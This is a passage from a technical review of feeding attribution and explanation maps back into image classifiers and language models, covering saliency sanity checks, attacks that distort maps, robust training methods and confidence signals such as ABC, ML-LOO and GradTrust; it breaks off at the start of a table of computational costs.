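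*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) steers a model by adding a constant to the attention logits of the instruction, and warns that excessive boosting can suppress relevant context. Suppose the instruction has 10% of the attention and the rest of the prompt has 90%. Adding 2 to the instruction's logits multiplies its weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before normalisation, which raises its share to 45%. Adding 4 raises it to 86% and leaves 14% for everything else, including any document the model needs to answer the question.

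### Accuracy and uncertainty

Almost all of these results are about accuracy, hallucination or following instructions. Bargal, Zhang, Allouche, Komorowski and their colleagues do not report predictive entropy or calibration error before and after feedback. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with three examples in which the probability of the correct answer rises as the image is cropped more tightly around the object.

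Attribution-guided decoding intervenes when entropy exceeds a threshold, which happens for about a fifth of tokens. But choosing a different token doesn't change the probabilities at that step, so the model is just as uncertain. Entropy at later steps could rise or fall.

A sharper probability distribution isn't always better. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) studies decoding that compares the predictions of different layers, and uses attention to choose which layer to compare. On two tests of factual accuracy, this did at least as well as DoLa, an established method that chooses the layer from the predictions themselves. DoLa tended to concentrate probability on one answer, which suits questions that reward a single best choice, while the attention-based versions spread it more evenly, which suits scoring that credits several correct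 answers.

### Misleading context

The tests only partly cover robustness to misleading context. In the hardest version of POPE, the questions are about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork in a photograph of a plate. LIME raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on it from 76.03% to 85.51%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 84.23% to 85.33%. The image is accurate in this test, but the model's learned associations are misleading. PASTA's tests include prompts that conflict with what the model learned in training, but the user tells the model which part to trust. In Komorowski and colleagues' tests with documents, the document always contains the answer. If it were wrong, choosing the tokens that depend on it most would favour the error.

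The same problem affects pruning, in which a system finds the passages behind an answer, deletes the others and asks again. *ContextCite* (2024) defines attribution for a whole response $R$ to a query $Q$ with context $C$. The response's probability, $p(R \mid C, Q)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One way to score a passage is to delete it and measure how much the logarithm of this probability falls.

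Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6 because one of its two passages is false. Without the false passage, the probability of that answer drops to 0.1. Without the accurate passage, it rises to 0.8. The scores are then

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 1.79 \quad \text{(false passage)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} \approx -0.29 \quad \text{(accurate passage)}$$

If the passage that supports the answer is false, keeping only that passage makes the error more likely. Deleting it raises the same keep-or-remove question as deleting a suspicious image region. Pruning is more promising when the other passages are merely irrelevant, because it removes distractions without removing evidence against the answer. To handle false passages, the system needs an independent reason to trust one source over another, such as its origin or its agreement with other documents.

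## What happens when the explanation is wrong or manipulated?

Even correct attribution scores can't show which passage or image region deserves trust, and the scores themselves can be wrong. A feedback loop uses the attribution map as a sensor, but the map can measure the wrong thing or give unsteady readings, and someone can tamper with it.

An error in an explanation map may do little harm when the map only informs a person. A doctor who sees a heatmap over the blank corner of a scan can ignore it, and the model's prediction stays the same. If the map is fed back into the model, the same error alters the second pass. Suppose four regions contribute +1.5, +1.0, −0.8 and −0.9 to the true class of a two-class model. These sum to 0.8, so the first pass gives the true class a probability of 0.69. A system that keeps the two highest-scoring regions should raise this to 0.92. If a faulty map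 ranks the last two regions highest, the system keeps those instead, and the probability falls to 0.15, which changes a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The loop also gives an attacker a second target. If $m(x)$ is the mask that the system computes from the map, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\ell\big(f(m(x+\delta) \odot (x+\delta)),\, y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

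An attacker's change appears in both the image and the mask, so the attacker can cause an error by moving the mask without changing the first prediction. A test that checks only the first prediction would count such an image as safe.

### Maps that don't reflect the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet a minimal requirement. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a useful map should change when the weights do. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it meets this requirement. To test deep networks, they replaced trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively, layer by layer, until all the weights were random, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they compared the network's maps with those of a network trained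 on shuffled labels.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps produced by Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that passes back only positive signals, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Such maps can still look convincing because they outline objects, but an edge detector does the same without using the classifier. A feedback loop that masked images with such a map would keep the same outlines whatever the network had learned.

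Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed the weight test, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for explanation-guided adversarial training. But a method passes if its maps have low similarity, which shows only that they depend on the weights. Maps that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless ran the test on its own image classifier and took low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

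Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either, because the results depend on the images used, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. In its experiment, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A developer who plans to act on a map would learn more from a test like this, on images similar to those the system will receive, than from a general pass or fail result for the method.

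*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The proof also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

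A complete attribution method can fail to show how the output responds to small changes in an input. Suppose two functions of a single input both equal 0 at $x=0$. The first rises steadily to 1 at $x=2$, while the second rises to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls to 1 at $x=2$. At $x=2$, any complete method with a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of 1 for both functions. Near that point, though, a small increase in the input raises the first function and lowers the second. A loop that used the score to decide whether to strengthen the input would therefore make the right choice for only one of them.

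The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not that they fail on every trained network. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which is neither complete nor linear. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. For example, a loop can measure the effect of masking a region by masking it and rerunning the model. Masking each cell of a 14 by 14 heatmap separately takes 196 forward passes and misses effects that appear only when two regions are masked together.

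Correlated features cause another difficulty. If two inputs always have equal values, two networks can make identical predictions even though one uses only the first input and the other uses only the second. A faithful ranking must put a different input first for each network, so it can't be stable across them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair). This matters for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A masking rule tuned on one network may behave differently after retraining, even if accuracy hasn't changed, although the result doesn't make the map of a single fixed network wrong.

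### Explanations that follow the output

A map might also rationalise a prediction by giving credit to whatever goes along with it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion and propose a score for it:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

$R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when someone alters that feature. $F$ measures whether features with high scores affect the output. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

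The score can be too low for an accurate map, because a good map should change when the output does. In the model $2x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the exact contributions, $2x_1$ and $x_2$. Changing $x_1$ changes its contribution and the output by the same amount, so $R = 1$. Even if $F$ is also 1, the score is only 0.71.

Their experiment with a misleading feature is more informative. They trained a network to recognise shapes, then added a bright pixel that was absent in training to the top left corner of test images with the label 1. In several of the four methods tested (Integrated Gradients, occlusion, SHAP and LIME), the attributions moved from the shape toward the pixel. A loop that kept the highest-scoring parts would keep the pixel and lose some of the shape.

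Tan and colleagues treat this as an error because the network learned its task without the pixel. But the network still receives the pixel as input and may respond to it. If it does, the map is correct. Removing the pixel and checking whether the output changes would test this. Their remedy alters each feature several times without changing the prediction and lowers the scores of features whose attributions vary a lot. On synthetic data, it reduced inversion by 1.8% on average, which is too little to make an unreliable map safe to act on.

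### Moving the map while the prediction stays put

A map can be faithful and still change greatly when the input changes slightly. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost a straight line, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.003 changes the output by only about 0.004, while the slope goes from 11 to about −9. Both slopes are correct, but a gradient map built from them would mark the input first as strong support and then as strong opposition.

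Attackers can exploit this in deep networks. As Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Ghorbani and colleagues found changes too small to see that distort a map without altering the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map resemble a target of the attacker's choice. The search has the form

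$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(A(x+\delta),\, A(x)\big) \quad \text{with the predicted class unchanged}$$

where $A$ is the map and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. In one illustration, a network still recognises three species of bird correctly while their maps take on an unrelated pattern. One of those maps comes from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, so coarse heatmaps aren't immune.

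Small changes to an input can greatly change its explanation. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, attacked an ordinary network on a reduced version of ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, only 8% of the 300 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 300. When Singh and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the overlap was 40% for Integrated Gradients, 14% for the plain gradient and 4.5% for GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to SHAP. Completeness ties the sum of the scores to the output, but it gives limited protection because an attacker can still change how the total is divided among the pixels.

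An attacker who controls training can also plant a backdoor that makes the network produce a misleading map whenever a trigger appears.

These experiments measured the maps without feeding them back, so they don't show how often a moved map would change a second prediction. The patch defences give some idea. Some later patches controlled the prediction while the heatmap's peak lay elsewhere, and in those cases a feedback loop would mask the wrong region.

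### Masked images are unfamiliar

Even with a perfect explanation map, the second pass can go wrong, because the network may react to the holes that masking leaves in the image. Tests that judge a map by removing its highest-scoring pixels have the same weakness, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) examines ways to avoid it.

An established remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It masks the pixels that an explanation method ranks as important throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the masked images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. By this measure, many popular explanation methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

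Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR underrates the maps. It removes the regions with the highest scores first, so regions with negative scores remain, and these often contain part of the object. They show that a region can have a negative score if it supports the right class but supports another class more. Suppose the logits are 1 for cat and 0 for dog, so the probability of cat is 0.73. A region then adds 1 to the cat logit and 1.8 to the dog logit. Its score is positive in a map of the cat logit, but it lowers the probability of cat to 0.55, so its score is negative in a map of that probability.

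This affects feedback as well as evaluation. A loop that deletes every region with a negative score could cut away part of the cat. That depends on whether the developer computed the map from the logit or the probability, which is easy to overlook.

Their alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the rest and retrains the network. In an example with 90% of the features removed, this gave accuracy more than 20% higher than ROAR's procedure, although the masked pictures looked similar. Removing the features with the largest scores regardless of sign gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal. So the maps in this example did identify useful pixels. But a retrained network's accuracy shows what information remains in the pictures, and the network in a feedback loop may be unable to use that information.

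A feedback system could fine-tune its classifier on masked images to prepare it for the second pass. Cai and colleagues propose a version of their test that fine-tunes only the final classification layer in this way. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because this step adds labels and extra training, the comparison would need a control that fine-tunes on randomly masked images. The shape of the mask could also reveal the first prediction, just as the explanations in Reflective-Net revealed the class they explained.

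### Training for stable maps

A developer can train a network so that small changes to an image alter its explanation map less. Singh and colleagues do this by making the gradient resemble the image. If the two were identical, the gradient could change only as much as the image does, which is very little under a small attack. Their training loss is lower when the gradient for the correct class is closer to the image than the gradient for the strongest wrong class is. At each step, the software searches for a small change to the image that increases this loss, then trains the network on the changed image.

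Ivankay and colleagues' method compares an image's Integrated Gradients maps before and after an attack. One version, AAT, adds a penalty to the classification loss when the attack lowers the correlation between the two maps. The other, AdvAAT, also trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent. Map overlap is the share of top-scoring pixels that stay top-scoring when an attacker tries to change the map. The two studies used different networks and settings, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

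| Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Ordinary | 95.26 | 0 | 40.25 |
| Singh and colleagues | Adversarial | 87.32 | 44.07 | 69.00 |
| Singh and colleagues | Gradient alignment | 89.84 | 37.58 | 92.90 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.0 | 17 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Adversarial | 80.3 | 43.9 | 66 |
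| Ivankay and colleagues | AAT | 73.7 | 0.4 | 86 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | AdvAAT | 72.2 | 24.9 | 90 |

The AAT row is the important one for feedback. The map hardly moves under attack, yet attackers can make the network misclassify nearly every image. At first this seems to contradict a bound that Singh and colleagues derive for complete maps:

$$|f_y(x) - f_y(x')| \le \sum_j |A_j(x) - A_j(x')|$$

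If no pixel's score changes much, the output for class $y$ can't change much either. But AAT rewards correlation, which ignores scale. A map that goes from (2, 1, 0) to (0.2, 0.1, 0) has a perfect correlation with the original and keeps the same top pixels, while its total falls from 3 to 0.3, so a stable ranking of pixels doesn't show that the prediction is stable. The search AAT uses in training also stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so it does little to prepare the network for attacks that go further.

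Gradient alignment did much better under attack, though not as well as adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise from 49.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it from 91.6% to 71.0% on images with fog and from 87.6% to 56.7% on images with altered contrast. On SVHN's house numbers, alignment raised the overlap only from 60.4% to 61.4%.

Alignment also depends on pixel brightness. Ivankay and colleagues point out that a black pixel has a value of zero and adds nothing to the alignment, whatever its gradient, so the method gives no guidance across most of an MNIST image. Their reproduction of the method reached an overlap of 52% on MNIST, compared with 76% for AAT. A gradient that resembles the photograph also isn't necessarily a better guide to what matters for the class, since bright background is part of the photograph too.

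A network's starting weights also affect how much an attack can change its maps. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random starting weights. With adversarial training, accuracy on clean images stayed between 98.8% and 99.1%, but map overlap under attack ranged from 11% to 40%. AAT narrowed that range to between 30% and 39%. Someone who checks only accuracy after retraining a model could miss a large change in the reliability of its maps.

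Both studies predate 2021. In a more recent comparison, Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains for stable Integrated Gradients maps and found it less accurate under PGD attack than ordinary training on six of eight datasets. Singh and colleagues had reported that the same method raised accuracy under attack from 19.9% to 75.2% on traffic signs, so its value seems to depend heavily on the data and settings.

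### How good does the guide have to be?

Explanation-guided adversarial training, the method of Chen and colleagues, penalises the network when its Grad-CAM map differs from a guide map, which is normally a greyscale copy of the image. To find out how much the guide's quality matters, they added random noise to it or replaced it with regions that people had marked. In other runs, they kept the greyscale guide and replaced Grad-CAM with another attribution method. The networks learned from one photograph collection, Caltech101, and the table gives percentage accuracy on three others. (One caption gives VOC2007 as the training set, but the baseline figures match the networks trained on Caltech101.)

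| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.11 | 34.66 | 48.01 |
| Grad-CAM, greyscale guide | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 |
| Grad-CAM, slightly noisy guide | 38.02 | 38.58 | 46.55 |
| Grad-CAM, very noisy guide | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 |
| Grad-CAM, guide marked by people | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 |
| SmoothGrad, greyscale guide | 40.51 | 44.50 | 50.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, greyscale guide | 35.79 | 42.44 | 50.94 |
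| Finer-CAM, greyscale guide | 38.49 | 44.44 | 45.16 |

Slight noise in the guide made little difference. Heavy noise lowered the VOC2007 result by 5.6 points and left the network seven points below ordinary training, so a bad guide can be worse than no guide. On the other two collections, the network still beat ordinary training even with heavy noise, which suggests that much of the gain there comes from other parts of the method. Guides marked by people helped most on SUN09 and VOC2007, where they added 6.4 and 10.2 points to the greyscale result. No attribution method was best on all three collections.

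Another experiment removed the guide but kept the adversarial term, which includes a penalty for unstable maps. Accuracy under attack was higher without the guide on five of eight datasets, equal on one and lower on two. On LabelMe, accuracy under attack was 11.3% with the guide but no adversarial term, compared with 55.7% for the full method. The guide therefore contributed little to adversarial robustness, although it often improved the measured quality of the maps.

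All this noise entered during training, where it can average out over thousands of images. A loop has only one map for each input, so an error in the map directly affects that answer. A suitable test would add increasing amounts of noise to the map between the first and second passes and record how much it takes for accuracy to fall below that of the first pass alone. Chen and colleagues suggest relying less on the guide when the model is uncertain. A loop could do the same, but they haven't tested the idea.

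### Building the prediction from the map

PiNets, the networks that Lobet and Chiaromonte designed, remove the gap between map and prediction. One part of the network produces a map $\hat\pi(x)$ with a coefficient for each pixel, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the pixels $z$:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{a} + \hat{b}^2 \sum_j \hat\pi_j(x)\, z_j$$

Here $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are learned constants. The map necessarily shows how the network combined the pixels in this last step, because the network calculates the prediction from it. In a variant, every $z_j$ equals 1, so the prediction depends only on the sum of the coefficients.

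But the map can still point to the wrong place. Suppose an image has four regions and only the first contains a triangle. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have the same sum and give the same prediction in this variant, but only the first shows where the triangle is. Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar failure when they used a simple layer to produce the map. The network classified the shapes accurately, but its maps located triangles hardly better than chance. It apparently computed the answer early on and then passed it through the map without using the map's layout.

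A decoder that preserves the spatial layout of the image largely fixed this on the synthetic shapes. Training on the correct map for 25 images, 3% of the training examples, made the maps nearly perfect. Someone has to draw the correct maps, though, and any bias in them would carry over to the network.

The only test on real images used satellite photographs of floods. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on the total area of water in each image and compared it with a network trained on maps that people had drawn. The PiNet's average error in the flooded area was 1,110 pixels, and the other network's was 2,582. But the PiNet's water map overlapped less with the true one, scoring 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the other network.

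Lobet and Chiaromonte didn't test PiNets against attackers. PiNets build the prediction from the map, so changing the sum of the map's coefficients changes the answer, but an attacker could still try to rearrange the coefficients without changing their sum. That would do no harm in a single pass, but it would matter if another stage used the map to crop or mask the image.

The simple PiNet layer also shows the risk of tuning a model against its own explanation signal. If training rewards maps that look stable, compact or centred on the object, the network may learn to produce such maps without changing the reasons for its predictions. AAT's maps kept their ranking under attack while its predictions failed. Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and Wang that optimised the score from a pixel-removal test. The resulting order of removal changed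 the prediction as much as possible but no longer explained the model. A developer who tunes a network on one measure of its maps therefore needs to check them with a measure not used in training.

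## Should the signal change the prediction or only flag the input?

A system can use an explanation map to change the prediction automatically, or to flag the input and then reject it, pass it to a fallback model or ask a person. Flagging is easier because it needs only evidence that the answer may be wrong, while correction also has to find the right answer. Flagging also limits the damage from an unreliable map, since a bad reading leads to a review instead of a wrong answer.

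### When correction beats deferral

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of 10,000 images wrong. An attribution signal flags 60% of the wrong predictions (600) and 5% of the right ones (450). Automatic correction fixes half of the flagged errors but makes a fifth of the flagged correct predictions wrong. A person who reviews the flagged images gets 4% of them wrong. The table also shows the results for a classifier that gets only 2% of the images wrong, with the other rates unchanged.

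| Action on flagged images | Errors (10% wrong at first) | Reviews | Errors (2% wrong at first) | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer alone | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Correct automatically | 790 | 0 | 238 | 0 |
| Defer to a person | 442 | 1,050 | 104 | 610 |

At the 10% error rate, deferral avoids 348 more errors than correction but requires about three reviews for each extra error avoided. Correction is therefore the better choice if avoiding an error isn't worth about three reviews, or if nobody can do the reviews in time.

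At the 2% rate, correction repairs 60 answers and spoils 98, so it does more harm than good. With $e$ as the first-pass error rate, correction helps only if

$$e \times 0.6 \times 0.5 > (1-e) \times 0.05 \times 0.2$$

which means that $e$ must exceed 3.2%. A loop that helps on corrupted images can thus do harm on clean ones. Deferral still removes almost half of the errors, but it now takes more than six reviews to avoid each one, so leaving the answers alone may be cheaper.

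### Attribution-based confidence

One way to flag an input is to test whether the prediction survives small changes to the evidence behind it. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, compute an attribution $A_j$ for each feature $x_j$ and convert the attributions into probabilities:

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

Software then makes many copies of the image, resets features to the baseline with these probabilities, and runs the network on each copy. The attribution-based confidence (ABC) is the share of copies that the network still assigns to the original class.

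With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, $A_j/x_j$ is the average gradient for feature $j$ along the path from black to the image, so it estimates how sensitive the output is to that feature. Changing pixels at random would be wasteful because most of them hardly affect the prediction.

In one illustration, an adversarial patch makes a network classify a sailing boat as a banana. When the software makes copies of the patched image with high-scoring pixels masked, the network classifies many of them as a boat again, whereas masked copies of the original photograph keep the boat label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster on the method, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with adversarial patches.

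Jha and colleagues also tested digits rotated and placed on photographic backgrounds. Confidence fell along with accuracy as the rotation increased from 0 to 50 degrees. This drop in confidence helps detect changed conditions, but a score used to choose images for review also has to separate correct from incorrect predictions at the same angle.

The score depends on how much of the image the software changes. The probabilities of changing each feature add up to 1, so if features change independently, copies differ from the original in only one value on average. In a photograph with 150,528 values, that would hardly ever change the label. The sailing-boat illustration masks 0.2% and 4% of the attributions. Masking 4% could cover a small object completely, which would give a correct prediction low confidence.

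ABC needs only a trained model, with no training data, held-out examples or ensemble. Jha and colleagues suggest using it in a simplex architecture, where a simpler, trusted component takes over when a check fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers ABC for this kind of runtime guard and concludes that a system would probably also need a separate guard for its operating environment. The system's developers would also have to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might manipulate the attributions, but argue that fooling both the model and its confidence score is harder than fooling the model alone.

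### Detecting attacks from the spread of the scores

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that attribution scores are more spread out on attacked images than on natural ones. They use leave-one-out attribution, which masks one pixel at a time and measures the fall in the predicted class's probability. They measure the spread as the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

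This simple version works poorly when an attack makes the network very confident in its wrong answer. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread for neurons in the middle layers, and trains a logistic regression on 1,000 natural and 1,000 attacked images to combine the measurements.

The table shows results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rivals are three detectors that examine the network's internal features. The C&W attack looks for a very small change to the image, with a setting for how confident the network should be in its wrong answer. The FGSM attack takes a single gradient step.

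| Attack in training | Attack in testing | ML-LOO AUC | Best rival's AUC | Attacks ML-LOO detects at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | C&W | 0.995 | 0.990 | 86% |
| C&W | PGD | 0.879 | 0.818 | 21% |
| C&W | FGSM | 0.796 | 0.730 | 4% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 0.649 | 25% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, low confidence | 0.711 | 0.641 | 12% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, high confidence | 0.988 | 0.966 | 87% |

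ML-LOO beat the other methods in every comparison, but its detection rate depends heavily on whether it was trained on the attack it has to detect. A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss most attacks. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against C&W but detected only 7% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Even the best case would create many unnecessary reviews if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacked. A detector that catches 86% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of natural images raises 86 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 92% of the reviews are unnecessary.

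The comparison doesn't include softmax confidence (the highest class probability) or an ensemble, and the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector, a neural network trained on saliency maps, because an attacker can target it and the classifier together. An attacker could try the same against ML-LOO, and adaptive attacks have defeated AmI, the face-recognition detector described earlier.

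### GradTrust and VOICE

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) propose GradTrust in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* to address natural mistakes rather than attacks. GradTrust sets a target of 1 for the ten most likely alternatives to the predicted class and 0 for every other class, including the predicted one. It then computes the gradient of the squared error with respect to the last layer's weights and takes the variance of each class's gradients. The score is the largest of these variances divided by the average of the others.

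As in introspective learning, each class's gradient $g_j$ only rescales the feature vector $h$, so

$$ \mathrm{Var}(g_j) \propto (z_j - t_j)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

where $z_j$ is the logit and $t_j$ the target. Since $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the same for every class, it cancels when one variance is divided by another. GradTrust therefore depends only on the logits, and a system could calculate it without a backward pass.

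Suppose the logits are 8, 3 and 1, and the targets are 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences are 64, 4 and 0, so the score is 64 divided by the mean of the other two, which is 2, giving 32. If the second logit rises to 7, the score drops to 3.6. The score resembles the margin, the gap between the two most likely classes. Unlike softmax, GradTrust changes when every logit increases by the same amount. Adding 2 to each of the original logits lowers the score from 32 to 10, although the class probabilities stay the same.

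Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the score on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their measure averages accuracy across cutoffs on the score, so higher values are better. MC-dropout runs one network several times with different neurons switched off, to approximate an ensemble with less compute.

| Network | Softmax | Margin | MC-dropout | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.9 | 79.0 | 54.2 | 92.1 |
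| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 66.4 | 92.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 90.7 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 87.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.1 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 90.2 |

GradTrust beat softmax on all 14 networks tested, while MC-dropout did worse than softmax on all of them. The margin beat GradTrust on five of the 14, mostly newer designs. On Kinetics-400, a set of videos labelled by action, GradTrust beat softmax on all five networks and beat the margin on three. The tests don't include an ensemble of separately trained networks.

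The measure is doubtful because it seems to depend on how the scores are spaced, whereas a system that defers the lowest-scoring images uses only their ranking. The negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does, yet Prabhushankar and AlRegib report 83.2 for negative log-likelihood on AlexNet and 72.9 for softmax. AlexNet also classifies only about 56% of ImageNet correctly, so with cutoffs evenly spaced by rank, even a perfect ranking would average $0.56(1 - \ln 0.56)$, or about 88%, which is less than GradTrust's 92.1. A test at fixed deferral rates, such as the lowest-scoring 5% or 10% of images, would show whether GradTrust finds more errors than softmax.

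*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) uses attribution maps. It computes a contrastive map for every alternative class with a probability above 0.00001. The variance of these maps at each pixel forms an uncertainty map. If the uncertainty map overlaps heavily with the ordinary explanation, the prediction relies on regions whose importance changes depending on which alternative class it is compared with.

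On 500 ImageNet images, the overlap was usually larger for wrong predictions. For VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, it averaged 0.52 when the network was wrong and 0.39 when it was right, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Swin transformer, two of the four explanation methods gave the opposite result. With Grad-CAM++, the overlap was 0.18 for wrong predictions and 0.21 for right ones. Raising the cutoff for counting a pixel as highlighted from 0.1 to 0.4 or more made the overlap larger for wrong predictions, but a developer would have to choose it in advance.

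A difference in averages doesn't show how many errors a flag would catch. If the VGG-16 overlaps followed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.2, a wrong prediction would have a larger overlap than a right one only 68% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be 97%. The number of classes above the probability threshold is also a sign of uncertainty, so a good control would use only that number and no maps.

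### Correcting only under a condition

A system can correct a known fault only when the current input shows a sign of it, which is a middle option between changing every answer and only flagging inputs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify skin lesions and have learned to rely on plasters, pen marks and reflections in the photographs.

Each of these artifacts corresponds roughly to a direction $v$ in the network's internal features, which the researchers estimate from images with and without the artifact. If $a$ holds the features of the current image and $\bar{a}$ is the average for images without the artifact, the correction is

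$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar{a})$$

where $v$ has length 1. For example, if $a = (5, 3)$, $\bar{a} = (1, 2)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the corrected features are (1, 3). The correction resets the first number to its usual value and leaves the second alone. The rest of the network then runs again on the new features.

Applying this correction to every image does damage because the direction also carries useful information. Pale skin, for instance, activates the direction for reflections. Bareeva and colleagues therefore tested two conditions for correcting an image. The class condition requires the network to predict a class associated with the artifact, such as benign keratosis for reflections. The detector condition requires a linear classifier to detect the artifact. The table shows accuracy on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. In the "reflection" rows, the researchers added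 a reflection to every image.

| Network | Test images | No correction | Every image | Class condition | Detector condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16 | Reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
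| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Requiring both conditions raised accuracy on clean images by 15 to 33 points compared with correcting every image. But the fairer baseline for a deployed system is no correction, and compared with that, correction helped only on images with reflections. The class condition alone raised accuracy on those images by 8 to 28 points but lowered it on clean images by up to 7 points. Requiring both conditions reduced the loss on clean images but fixed fewer errors.

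When every image had a reflection, correcting every image worked best for VGG-16. Correcting only the images that the detector flagged recovered much less accuracy, probably because the detector missed many of the added reflections, although it was 93.4% accurate on held-out examples. For ResNet-18, correcting only the flagged images resulted in lower accuracy than making no corrections.

Neither condition uses an attribution map. Bareeva and colleagues propose a third condition, which would correct an image only when an attribution map shows that the artifact contributed to the prediction. This could avoid changing images in which the artifact is present but irrelevant. They didn't test this condition, and someone would still have to identify the artifact in advance.

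### The cost of an explanation

The number of passes through the network varies greatly between methods. These counts include the first pass, and the count in the ABC row is for 100 altered copies.

| Signal | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
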